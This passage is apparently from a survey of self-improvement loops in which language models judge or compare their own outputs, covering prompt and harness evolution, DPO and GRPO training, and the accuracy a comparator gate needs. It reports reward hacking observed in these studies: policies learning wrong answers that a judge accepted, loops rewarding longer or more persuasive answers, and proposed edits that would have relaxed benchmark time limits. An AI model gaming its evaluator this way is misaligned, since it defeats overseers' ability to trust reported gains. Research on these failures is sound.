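ADRS and ShinkaEvolve have no separate validation set. They pick parents with the full task evaluator, the resource-intensive part that a comparator is meant to replace. Liu and colleagues varied how much of this evaluator the engine kept. They tested five engine-task pairings, each with Qwen3-8B and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the comparator. The agent was always Qwen3-8B.

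Without any reward, the pairwise gate beat the original engine in four of the ten comparisons. On transaction scheduling, it scored 7% lower with Qwen3-8B as comparator and 14% lower with Haiku.

The strongest variant added the pairwise gate but kept the full evaluator for picking parents. It beat the original engine in six comparisons and tied in one. The clearest gains were in circle packing, where the program tries to maximize the sum of the circles' radii. With Qwen3-8B as comparator, the sum rose from 1.92 to 2.25 under ADRS and from 1.79 to 2.26 under ShinkaEvolve. Liu and colleagues infer that the gate matters most. They may be right, but a builder who adopts this variant still has to write the evaluator, because the comparator adds a useful filter without replacing it.

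The original engine uses no comparator, so its two results for each task appear to be repeat runs. Its circle-packing totals under ADRS were 1.92 and 2.05. Given that spread, the strongest variant's gains look real, but the reward-free gate's score of 1.94 looks like a tie with the original engine.

These experiments also include a rare direct test of pairwise against pointwise judging. In one variant, the same models scored each program separately, and those scores guided the search. The reward-free pairwise gate did better in eight of ten comparisons, tied in one, and did worse in one by 0.01 points. In these experiments, the old argument that comparing is easier than scoring holds for language models.

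### Rewriting a team's instructions

Lee and colleagues apply Recursive Harness Self-Improvement to a larger object, a harness text that describes each agent's role in a team, the information the agents must pass on, and the order in which they work. The model's weights and the underlying coding tool stay the same.

In each round, a coding agent carries out the task with the current harness and produces a repository of code, results and a written report. A comparator reads excerpts from this repository and the previous round's, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Another model, the optimizer, rewrites the harness using the record of past comparisons. The loop stops when too few tasks show an improvement over the previous round.

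This loop has no gate to reject a bad change. The optimizer always starts from the current harness, even if that harness's output has just lost to the previous output, so recovery depends on the optimizer detecting the problem and undoing the change.

The optimizer never receives the comparator's scoring criteria, but it receives the comparator's written reasons, which reveal a good deal about the criteria. In one example from the appendix, the comparator declared a tie between two financial research projects and noted that the report called a result statistically significant although the results file gave p = 0.122. This criticism, unlike the tie itself, gives the optimizer something specific to change. The ablations examine how the harness text changes from round to round, but none removes the comparisons while keeping the criticism, so the value of the pairwise verdict itself is unknown.

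Lee and colleagues tested the loop on 30 tasks, ten each from quantitative finance, robotics and pharmaceutical research. A language model wrote the tasks from job advertisements. One requires a network that predicts the angles of protein side chains, along with a paper-style report, five plots, reproducible code and a file of metrics.

They then compared the improved harness with a simpler way to get better work, letting the model reason for longer. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30 tasks, averaged over two judge models and three random seeds. If each task were a coin flip, 20 or more wins would occur about 5% of the time, but the lead persisted in rounds three and four. Opus 4.7 also overtook its higher-effort settings after one round, and Opus 4.8 did so after two.

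The improved harness also cost less to run than the strongest settings, by 7% for Sonnet and by about 60% for Opus 4.8, where the comparison was with "ultracode", a setting with a built-in team of agents. These figures appear to cover one run with the finished harness and exclude the earlier runs needed to produce it. The harness didn't make up for a weaker model, since Sonnet with the improved harness didn't consistently match Opus 4.7.

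Language models decided all these wins, using the same protocol and six criteria as the comparator that guided the loop: complete deliverables, sound methods, reproducibility, presentation, engineering and relevance to the task. The result shows that the loop learned to satisfy this kind of judge, but not whether the research improved, because the judge reads the repository without running it and relies on the agent's own metrics.

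The harness for the protein task began with ten general roles for drug discovery. A later version added agents that check whether every required file exists and is listed in the index, and whether each number in the report matches the results file. These checks are worthwhile, but under a judge that rewards complete and consistent deliverables, they could raise the win rate without making the predicted angles more accurate.

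An independent test would rerun the code and measure its predictions on proteins the agent had never seen. For the trading tasks, it could use market data from after the project ended. Such tests could show whether the science had improved or only the write-up. They would also catch projects that win comparisons with impressive numbers nobody can reproduce.

Lee and colleagues varied the judge model and the random seed, but in the appendix they don't describe swapping the two submissions to control for presentation order. The sample prompt also includes labels, "for orientation only", showing which type of run produced each submission, so a judge given this prompt is not blind.

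### Improving one answer at a time

Duel-Evolve, a self-paired loop from Karlekar and colleagues, comes closer to a clean test. It evolves a separate pool of answers for each question. The loop gives the comparator each pair in both orders and discards the result if the two verdicts disagree.

For mathematics, Karlekar and colleagues used 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench and a small model, Gemma-3-4b. The search used no labels. When it ended, the program returned the answer with the highest estimated strength, which the researchers then checked against the known solution. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and eventually reached 94%. The best competing method was at least 20 points behind.

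That competitor was *Feedback Descent*, a 2025 method by Yoonho Lee, Boen and Finn, which Karlekar and colleagues rebuilt from its description. It keeps only the best answer so far and compares each new attempt with it. Duel-Evolve keeps many answers and draws on all past comparisons, so one mistaken verdict is less likely to eliminate a good answer. The performance gap between the methods suggests that keeping this history helps, although they also differ in how they generate new answers.

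On MathBench, a Best-of-N baseline that used the same pairwise selection on independent answers, without evolving them, did about as well as ordinary prompting with examples. Evolving the answers therefore added a lot, but it required twelve new answers in each of 150 generations, or 1,800 answers to a single question, plus the comparisons. Most of the gain came in the first 120.

Duel-Evolve instructs its comparator to choose the candidate with "the most convincing reasoning and final answer", so the loop selected for persuasiveness. On these problems persuasive answers were usually correct, whereas Zhou's pointwise judge accepted more and more wrong answers to grade-school problems. Duel-Evolve's comparator saw the reasoning and chose between two candidates. The method also left the model's weights unchanged, so it did not train the writer to be more persuasive. Karlekar and colleagues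 warn that their method will amplify a systematic preference for confidence over correctness, especially in open-ended work such as summarization.

On the 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the search did have outside help, because the writer and the comparator both saw results from one to four public tests per problem. A much larger hidden set of tests measured success. Duel-Evolve solved 37.4% of the problems with the larger Gemma-3-27b, over 12 percentage points more than Feedback Descent or GEPA. The comparison with GEPA isn't quite direct, because GEPA looks for one prompt that works across problems while Duel-Evolve works on each problem separately. Best-of-N also beat GEPA, so the comparator was useful on code even without evolution.

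### Reading the code before running the test

Fu and colleagues keep the benchmark in Fast Tree-search and use the comparator to save time and money. Ten of its verdicts cost 44 cents, while testing one agent on 50 programming tasks costs about $6.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has 225 programming tasks in six languages, the starting agent solved 14.2% with o3-mini as its model. The search without a comparator raised this to 29.8%, and the search with GPT-5.4 as comparator reached 35.1%. Three further runs with a comparator reached between 32.0% and 35.6%, and the search with GPT-5-mini as comparator reached 31.6%. The comparator therefore added perhaps two to six points to the 15.6-point gain from the search alone.

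On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, Fu and colleagues compared the agent that the comparator ranked highest with the agent that scored best on the 50 tasks used in the search. The comparator's choice had solved 18 of those tasks and the top scorer 19. Over three runs of the full benchmark, the comparator's choice averaged 36.7% and the top scorer 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%.

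The difference came from two faults in the top scorer's code. Its main improvement was a program to check its own work, but a setting switched this off by default. The agent also started a new command-line session for every command, although it was described as keeping state between commands. The comparator found both faults by reading the code, and wrote that the checker "likely does nothing on default runs". A lucky score on 50 tasks had hidden them. This supports using a comparator alongside a noisy test, although the evidence comes from one search.

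The strength of the comparator mattered most near the top of the ranking. Fu and colleagues tested every agent from the search on the full benchmark and compared the results with the comparator's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.72 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means identical rankings, and 0.71 in a separate search with the weaker GPT-5. But among each comparator's own top five agents, GPT-5.4 ordered every pair correctly, while GPT-5 ordered only half correctly, no better than chance. A weaker comparator could steer this search away from bad agents, but it couldn't reliably identify the best one.

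The comparator also ranked agents more accurately when it read their complete source files. On Polyglot, its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the test results when it read both agents' full files, and 0.40 when it read the starting code and the list of changes. Showing each pair in both orders made little difference and roughly doubled the cost, so Fu and colleagues left it out.

Fu and colleagues got their best results with a comparator stronger than the model inside the coding agent, so the loop had outside help from the comparator as well as from the benchmark. Some proposed changes would have relaxed the benchmark's test conditions, for instance by extending the time limits, so the researchers blocked all edits to the test code.

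Only Duel-Evolve's mathematics experiment combined a search free of outside information with an external check at the end.

| Loop | What it compared | External information it still used | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Adaptive Focus | Outputs of two prompts | Validation labels to pick parents and the final prompt | Known answers or programmed checks on a test set |
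| Liu and colleagues, Soft Elo | Outputs of two prompts | Validation labels to pick the final prompt | Known answers or programmed checks on a test set |
| Liu and colleagues, best variant for code | Parent and child programs | Full task evaluator to pick parents | The same task evaluator |
| Lee and colleagues | Latest and previous repositories | No labels or test scores | Language-model judges with the same criteria |
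| Karlekar and colleagues, mathematics | Two answers to one question | None | Known answers |
| Karlekar and colleagues, code | Two programs for one problem | Results of public tests | Hidden tests |
| Fu and colleagues | Source code of two agents | Benchmark scores on a subset of tasks | Full benchmark |

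## Loops that train a model on its own comparisons

Other loops use the comparator's verdicts to update the model's weights. The model samples several answers to each prompt and judges them. The loop turns the verdicts into training data, and the model trained on that data starts the next round.

### How one pair changes the weights

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the DPO algorithm, which trains the policy on pairs of winning and losing answers without the separate reward model that Christiano and colleagues used. If the comparator chose answer y_w over answer y_l for the prompt x, the loss is

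−ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer is under the model in training than under the reference, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. With a small β, the model has to move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

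Suppose the reference model gives the winning summary a log-probability of −60 and the losing one −58, so it's about seven times as likely to write the loser as the winner. Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln ½ = 0.69. After some updates, the winner's log-probability has risen by 5 to −55 and the loser's has fallen by 5 to −63, so the bracket equals 10. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(1) = 0.31, and the model is now about 3,000 times as likely to write the winner as the loser.

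The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.31 if the preferred summary's log-probability had fallen to −62 and the other's to −70. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred summary less likely.

Each pair also has a weight, which in this example falls from 0.5 to 0.27 as the model comes to agree with the verdict. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate. The drawback for a loop with a fallible comparator is that DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

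The formula comes from an older objective, which maximizes a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The best policy under that objective has

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

Solving for the reward r gives β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. DPO in effect fits a Bradley–Terry model whose strengths come from the policy's own probabilities. So it also assumes that a single utility explains all the verdicts, which is false when the comparator's preferences are cyclic.

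### How win counts become rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, can use more than two answers at once. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits the change in any one update.

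In SERL's four-answer example, the win rates were 67%, 67%, 33% and 33%. Their average is 50% and their standard deviation is about 17 percentage points, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which deals with long open-ended answers, includes this approach as a baseline. The judge compares every pair of answers, and each answer's win rate becomes its reward.

Win rates produce winners unless all the answers tie. If all four summaries contain a wrong figure, two of them may still get an advantage of +1, whereas a correct-or-incorrect reward would give all four an advantage of zero and cause no update. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) see this as a benefit, since a comparator can still prefer the clearer of two correct proofs. But when the answers don't differ in correctness, the training signal comes entirely from the comparator's other preferences.

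### Single scores made into pairs

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known predecessor of these loops, trained models on pairs of answers but scored each answer separately. It first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The resulting model, model 1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times. The loop paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, dropped ties, and trained the next model on the pairs with DPO. Two rounds produced models 2 and 3.

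The win rate doubled on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Tests with known answers did not show a similar gain.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
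| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice tests in many subjects | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

Yuan and colleagues note that the longer answers may have contributed to the higher win rate. They attribute the small losses on the tests to training prompts that had little to do with the skills tested. This is plausible, but it means the external checks measured something other than what the loop was meant to improve. In a more relevant blind comparison on 50 prompts, human judges agreed with GPT-4 that later models had a larger lead over the baseline, although the judges were the paper's authors.

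The model also became a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs without any new grading examples. The loop partly relied on another company's model, Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop each round of training.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, deliberately trained the judge. Their model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, still scored answers one at a time. It made pairwise comparisons only as a "meta-judge", when it compared two of its own written judgments of the same answer. The loop fitted Elo scores to these comparisons and used the best and worst judgments as a DPO pair.

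To control length, the loop chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the bottom score. In the final round, if the scores ran from 3 to 5, any answer with at least 4.2 counted as near the top. After four rounds, answers averaged 2,003 characters, compared with 1,899 for the original model. Without length control in the last round, they would have averaged 2,212.

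GPT-4 again judged the results. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. However, after one round of training, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge's average score also rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers apart. In the last two rounds, Wu and colleagues trained the model only on answering, not on judging. They suggest that comparing answers directly might avoid the problem.

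### SERL: every answer against every other

Ou and colleagues took that step in 2025. In SERL, Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and gives four verdicts on each of the six pairs, two in each order. These 24 verdicts determine the answers' rewards through the Copeland-style win rates described earlier. GRPO trains the model on the answers and the verdicts together.

A win counts only if the two answers' lengths are within about 20% of each other, and its value is the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 110-word summary that beats a 100-word one earns 0.91 of a win, while a 90-word summary that beats the same 100-word one earns 1.11. Without this rule, the model's output in the summarization experiment grew from about 600 tokens to over 1,000 within a few rounds.

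The judge's reward is +1 for a verdict that agrees with the final ranking, −1 for one that contradicts it, and 0 if the two answers tie. During training, the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, and Ou and colleagues interpret the 0.6 as 80% accuracy in "global consistency". But each verdict helps form the ranking it is checked against. Leaving aside the length rule, a judge that chose all 24 verdicts at random would average about 0.29, and one that always preferred the more confident summary would average the maximum of 1.

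On AlpacaEval 2.0, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 52.37% to 59.90% and its ordinary win rate from 55.07% to 69.88%. Average answer length fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017. The 59.90% figure seems to come from a favorable checkpoint or run, since the paper's step-by-step record shows 58.20% after 48 steps. Most of the gain depended on the judge's reward and on swapping the order of answers. The length-controlled rate was 54.50% without the reward. It was 54.01% without the swapping, because the judge came to favor whichever answer it saw second.

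The trained model also beat the original in summarization (62.8% win rate) and story writing (61.5%). Its summaries were 12% longer than the original model's and its stories 21% longer, although the story prompt asked for about 200 words.

All these results come from judges in the GPT-4 family. In the published examples of summarization and story writing, the evaluator, GPT-4o, used the same criteria as the judge inside the loop. Ou and colleagues show that GPT-4 Turbo gives similar verdicts to GPT-4o, but this doesn't rule out errors that the two models share. In one example, the trained model summarized a football report and wrote that a player "was criticized for perceived dives", but the article describes only one. GPT-4o called the summary factually accurate and preferred it to its rival, which also had faults. An external check would have to compare the claims in each summary with the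 article.

Training on an external reward can also lead to poor results. Ou and colleagues trained one model to maximize ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Its summaries ended up about a fifth as long as SERL's, and GPT-4o preferred SERL's almost every time.

The older loops did badly when Ou and colleagues repeated them on Qwen3-8B without the human grading examples. Self-Rewarding scored 51.29% on AlpacaEval 2.0, lower than the untrained model. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73% after one round but fell to 52.45% by the fourth. The original gains may have depended on the human examples, or on starting from weaker models with more room to improve.

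### Opponents chosen by Elo rating

Zhao and colleagues compare the model's answers with those of other models instead of with each other. Their policy is Qwen2.5-7B, with a starting Elo rating of 1350. Its three opponents are larger or newer Qwen models, with ratings of 1400, 1700 and 2000. For each prompt, the program picks an opponent M with probability proportional to

exp(−|R_policy − R_M| / T)

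where R stands for a rating and T controls how strongly the program favors close matches. With T = 200, the policy at first meets the weakest opponent 79% of the time and the strongest 4% of the time. If its own rating reaches 2000, these proportions are reversed. A frozen Qwen3-14B acts as comparator, so the loop isn't self-paired. An answer earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and also gets 0 if it is over 300 words longer than its opponent's.

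Zhao and colleagues call this "co-evolutionary", but the opponents never change, since the program stores their answers before training. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by a model, the policy's score rose from 7.84 to 8.04 and then dropped to 7.82. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the decline of the policy's main opponent, which is doubtful because stored answers can't get worse. The scores they cite belong to a different policy, which they had trained against that opponent alone.

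On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate rose from 33.4% to 51.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%. Zhao and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but a gap this large suggests much of the gain came from longer answers. Conventional training on a pointwise reward model reached 49.0% and 37.4%, so the advantage of the Elo method was small. A policy trained only against a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model had a higher length-controlled rate after 100 and 300 steps, though not after 500.

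The comparator was also not very accurate. On pairs of creative texts that experts had graded on a five-point scale, it chose the better text 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the difference in grade. Its accuracy was only 56% even when the grades differed by four points, the maximum.

### Self-assigned rewards with known answers

Mathematics is a harder test because an external check can show whether the model has really improved. Yuan and colleagues saw little improvement there, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to such results by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) uses problems that are easier to check than to solve. Its pointwise judge, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B, read each final answer without the reasoning and labeled it correct or incorrect, and GRPO trained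 the policy on these labels.

In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3 and 7 (7 × 3 − 2). Accuracy rose by about 20% over the starting model whether the reward came from the judge or from a program that checked the arithmetic. Responses grew longer at similar rates in both cases, so longer responses aren't always a sign that a model is exploiting its judge.

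This result required a carefully worded judge prompt. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts, and under the three less explicit ones the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. They revised the wording to reduce these false positives, which they could measure only because they had a program that could check whether an answer was correct. The judge's design therefore relied on correct answers, even though the training did not use them.

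Qwen2.5-7B then attempted 9,000 practice integrals, of a kind it could also generate itself, and judged its own solutions. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43% and then leveled off. A program and manual marking confirmed the answers. A judge can evidently help train a model to solve problems that the judge itself often gets wrong. In another run, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, judged a stronger policy and helped it improve from 50% to 67%.

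### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model's verdicts on its own answers contain no information from outside the model, so it's not obvious how it could learn anything from them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that such training makes existing knowledge easier to reach. They call this "sharpening", because the model shifts probability towards the answers it already rates most highly by some measure of its own.

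A model can rate an answer highly and still fail to write it. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it gives each of two explanations half the time, while after "No" it always gives the same one. A program that picks the most likely word at each step will start with "Yes" and produce an answer with a total probability of 30%, even though the "No" answer has a probability of 40%. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely whole answer can be extremely hard. Training can do that search once and store the result in the weights.

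Huang and colleagues study the case where the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's own probability. With the same penalty for leaving the reference that underlies DPO, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

where π_base is the original model. With β = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes repeated rounds, in which the reward comes from the latest model each time. A second round would take these answers to 87%, 11% and 2%. If the first answer is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 87%. If the second is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 11%. The order of the answers never changes, and an answer with zero probability stays there.

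Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem, kept the one with the highest probability, and trained the model on the answers they kept. They used known answers as an external check on accuracy. At the best checkpoint, Phi-3.5-Mini showed a relative accuracy gain over the original model's word-by-word choices of 19% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 2% on GSM8K.

Choosing from more samples sometimes reduced accuracy. Some models were too weak for their own probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases, the rule selected short answers that left out useful reasoning, because answers with fewer words have higher probabilities. The judged loops had the opposite bias, towards long answers.

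The theory also implies a limit on what sampling can find. The number of samples a loop needs grows with the average of 1/π_base(y*|x), where y* is the model's top-rated answer. An answer with a 2% chance would appear in only about 8% of SERL's groups of four. Huang and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration can overcome this limit, but only for models with a suitable mathematical structure.

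Their proofs and experiments don't cover judges, though their definition of sharpening does. Unlike a probability, a comparator can rank the 30% answer above the 50% one, which helps if the model judges better than it writes. Ou and colleagues' results hint at such a difference. A method that trained Qwen3-8B on its own confidence scored 52.11% on AlpacaEval 2.0, no better than the untrained model, while SERL's comparisons produced a clear gain. But GPT-4 judged the answers, so the gain may also reflect preferences it shares with Qwen3-8B.

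Yuan and colleagues similarly interpret their weak results in mathematics and logic as a sign that the loop mainly helps a model use what it already knows. Sharpening could also explain why Simonds and colleagues' model leveled off at 43%, although they suspect the frozen judge was the cause. Higher accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show that a model has learned something new, because accuracy also rises when the model gives a rare correct answer more often. Evidence of new ability would have to come from problems that the trained model solves but the original model fails to solve in a very large number of attempts.

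## How accurate a comparator must be

A comparator can be wrong fairly often and still help an agent improve, as long as enough of the proposed edits are good. A short calculation gives the accuracy it needs.

### The break-even point of a gate

Suppose a share b of the proposed edits are true improvements and the rest are regressions, and the comparator judges either kind correctly with probability q. The gate then accepts improvements at a rate of bq per proposal and regressions at a rate of (1 − b)(1 − q). Accepted improvements outnumber accepted regressions when

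bq > (1 − b)(1 − q)

The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − b − q + bq. The term bq cancels, which leaves

q > 1 − b

If half the agent's proposed edits help, the comparator has to be right more than 50% of the time for most of the edits it accepts to be helpful. If only a fifth help, it has to be right more than 80% of the time.

With b = 0.2 and q = 0.7, 20 of every 100 rewrites of the summarizer's prompt are good, and the gate accepts 14 of them. It also accepts 24 of the 80 bad ones, so about 63% of the accepted rewrites are harmful, even though most of the comparator's verdicts are correct. Accepting everything would be much worse, since it would let in 60 more regressions than improvements instead of 10 more. But rejecting every rewrite would be better than either.

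The calculation assumes that gains and losses are equally large. If the average regression does twice as much damage as the average improvement does good, q must exceed 0.89 instead of 0.8. The calculation also assumes that the comparator recognizes improvements and regressions equally well. If it doesn't, the ratio between the two acceptance rates matters instead. With b = 0.2, the gate must accept improvements at more than four times the rate at which it accepts regressions. A cautious gate that accepts 40% of improvements and 5% of regressions easily meets this condition, although it rejects most improvements.

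Many real edits have no effect. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 49 public software-engineering skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The pass rate stayed the same for 39 of them, so at most 10 were improvements. Neutral edits like these make b small without making the gate dangerous, because break-even depends only on the balance between improvements and regressions.

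That balance probably worsens during a run. Early rewrites fix obvious faults and later ones have less to fix, so a comparator that was accurate enough in round 5 may be below break-even by round 50. The danger is greatest in loops that keep only the latest winner, because a loop that keeps a pool of versions can accept a bad child without ever choosing it as a parent.

### Why extra votes help less than expected

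A builder can ask for several verdicts and take the majority. With three independent verdicts, the majority is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If each verdict is independently correct with probability q = 0.7, a majority of three is correct with probability 0.784 and a majority of five with probability 0.837. In the example above, the harmful share of accepted rewrites falls from 63% with one vote to 52% with three and 44% with five, which is below the 50% break-even point.

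These figures hold only if the verdicts are independent. Suppose one pair of summaries in five contains a trap, such as a confident misreading of a table, that fools the comparator every time. On the other pairs it is right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. Three votes now raise accuracy only to 76.6%, and five to 78.7%. No number of votes could raise it above 80%, so with b = 0.2 this gate could at best break even. Adding comparators from other model families, like those Liu and colleagues tried, would help only with traps that fool some of the models but not others.

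It is usually better to spread verdicts over more documents than to concentrate them on a few. Wang and colleagues tested how well a model performed without each skill in a library. A judge marked each attempt separately against a checklist, and they sorted the skills by whether the model's unaided score reached a threshold. They misclassified 11.4% of the skills when they used one attempt at each of three tasks, and 16.1% when they used three attempts at a single task. The choice of task affected the scores more than chance differences between attempts did.

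Detecting small improvements takes far more than a few votes, even if every verdict is correct. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a test on 314 questions, each answered with and without a skill, could measure the skill's contribution only to within about 0.04. The loop acted on differences about ten times smaller.

### When judging is easier than producing

A self-paired loop needs a model that can recognize a better answer more reliably than it can write one. The resulting room for improvement, called the generation–verification gap, is how much a model's output improves when the model filters its own attempts.

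The simplest case shows what the gap depends on. A model answers correctly with probability p, writes two answers, and keeps the one it prefers. If exactly one is correct, it picks that one with probability q. Its accuracy after choosing is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is higher than p by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. With p = 0.1 and the same q, it rises only from 10% to 13.6%, because the model rarely has a correct answer to choose. With q = 0.5, accuracy doesn't rise, no matter how often the model's answers are correct.

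Judging is easier when an answer can be checked with little work. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking one only requires differentiating it. This helps explain how Simonds and colleagues could train a model using a judge that often failed to solve the training problems itself. Comparing answers can also make judging easier. If two summaries differ in a single figure, the comparator only has to look up that figure in the source document.

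Other questions are no easier to judge than to answer. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't tell which of two dates is right. To notice that a summary leaves out the most important finding, a comparator has to work out what that finding is, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Reading a candidate answer can even make a model less accurate. GPT-4, for example, accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems that it could solve on its own.

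### Judges limited by their own ability

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) express this limit as a formula. They argue that a judge with no reference answer can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem. In their model, the judge solves the problem itself, gets the right answer with probability c, and accepts the candidate's answer if the two match. They exclude tasks where answers are easy to check or a marking guide is available, because the judge could do better on those.

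Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. The judge accepts a correct candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

AUC, or "area under the curve", is a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. It equals 0.5 for a judge that can't separate them. On questions with four options, a judge that solves 60% has an AUC of 0.73, and one that solves 25%, the rate expected from guessing, has an AUC of 0.5. When answers are free text, two independent mistakes almost never match, so the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2, where c is the fraction of problems the judge solves. A judge that solves 42% of such problems can reach 0.71, so a judge can be useful even if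 it usually fails at the task.

Shared errors lower this ceiling. If the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate with probability ρ, the AUC is ½(1 + c − ρ). A judge that solves 40% of the questions (c = 0.4) and matches half of the agent's wrong answers (ρ = 0.5) has an AUC of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect models with similar training data to share many errors, and every loop in which a model judges its own answers falls into this category.

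In a test of the formula, an optimizer rewrote the skill document of an agent built from Claude Haiku. Claude Sonnet scored the agent's answers one at a time, but at first its scores did not affect the loop. On five-option research mathematics, Sonnet solved 27% of the questions and its scores had an AUC of 0.49. On factual questions, it solved 57% and its scores had an AUC of 0.74, just under the predicted maximum of 0.78. Judges from four other model families also had AUCs near chance on the mathematics and between 0.67 and 0.80 on the factual questions.

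One of the five main measurements exceeded the bound. Haiku, judging answers to graduate-level science questions, scored 0.79 against a maximum of 0.69. That score comes from comparing answers to different questions, so a judge can score well just by recognizing which questions are easy. On the factual questions, Sonnet's AUC was 0.86 when the right and wrong answers were to different questions and 0.74 when they were to the same question. The lower figure is the relevant one for a gate, which compares two versions on the same documents.

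Published benchmark scores can also exaggerate a judge's competence. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions if unfinished attempts were left out and 63% if they counted as failures. It scored 55% on a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

Chen, Wei and colleagues then let judges control the gate and compared the results with those from a gate that used known answers and one that decided at random.

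| Task | Gate | Harmful edits accepted | Good edits rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Known answers | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Factual questions | Judge with AUC 0.74 | 0% | 44% | 82.5% |
| Factual questions | Judge with AUC 0.62 | 33% | 33% | 84.2% |
| Factual questions | Random | 33% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 0% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Mathematics | Judge with AUC 0.43 | 50% | 50% | 23.8% |
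| Mathematics | Random | 25% | 25% | 35.0% |

The better judge on factual questions accepted no harmful edits, which put it well above break-even, but its agent finished below the random gate's. The difference may be luck, since each gate had only two or three runs and the ranges overlapped. On mathematics the ranges didn't overlap, and the judge did real damage. This trial supports using the formula to rule out bad judges, but it gives no evidence that a judge that passes the formula's test will produce a better agent than a random gate.

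The formula describes judges that score one answer at a time. A comparator that reads two answers together can use the differences between them, but if the task has one correct answer that is hard to check, the comparator still has to determine which answer is right.

### False passes and the skills nobody removes

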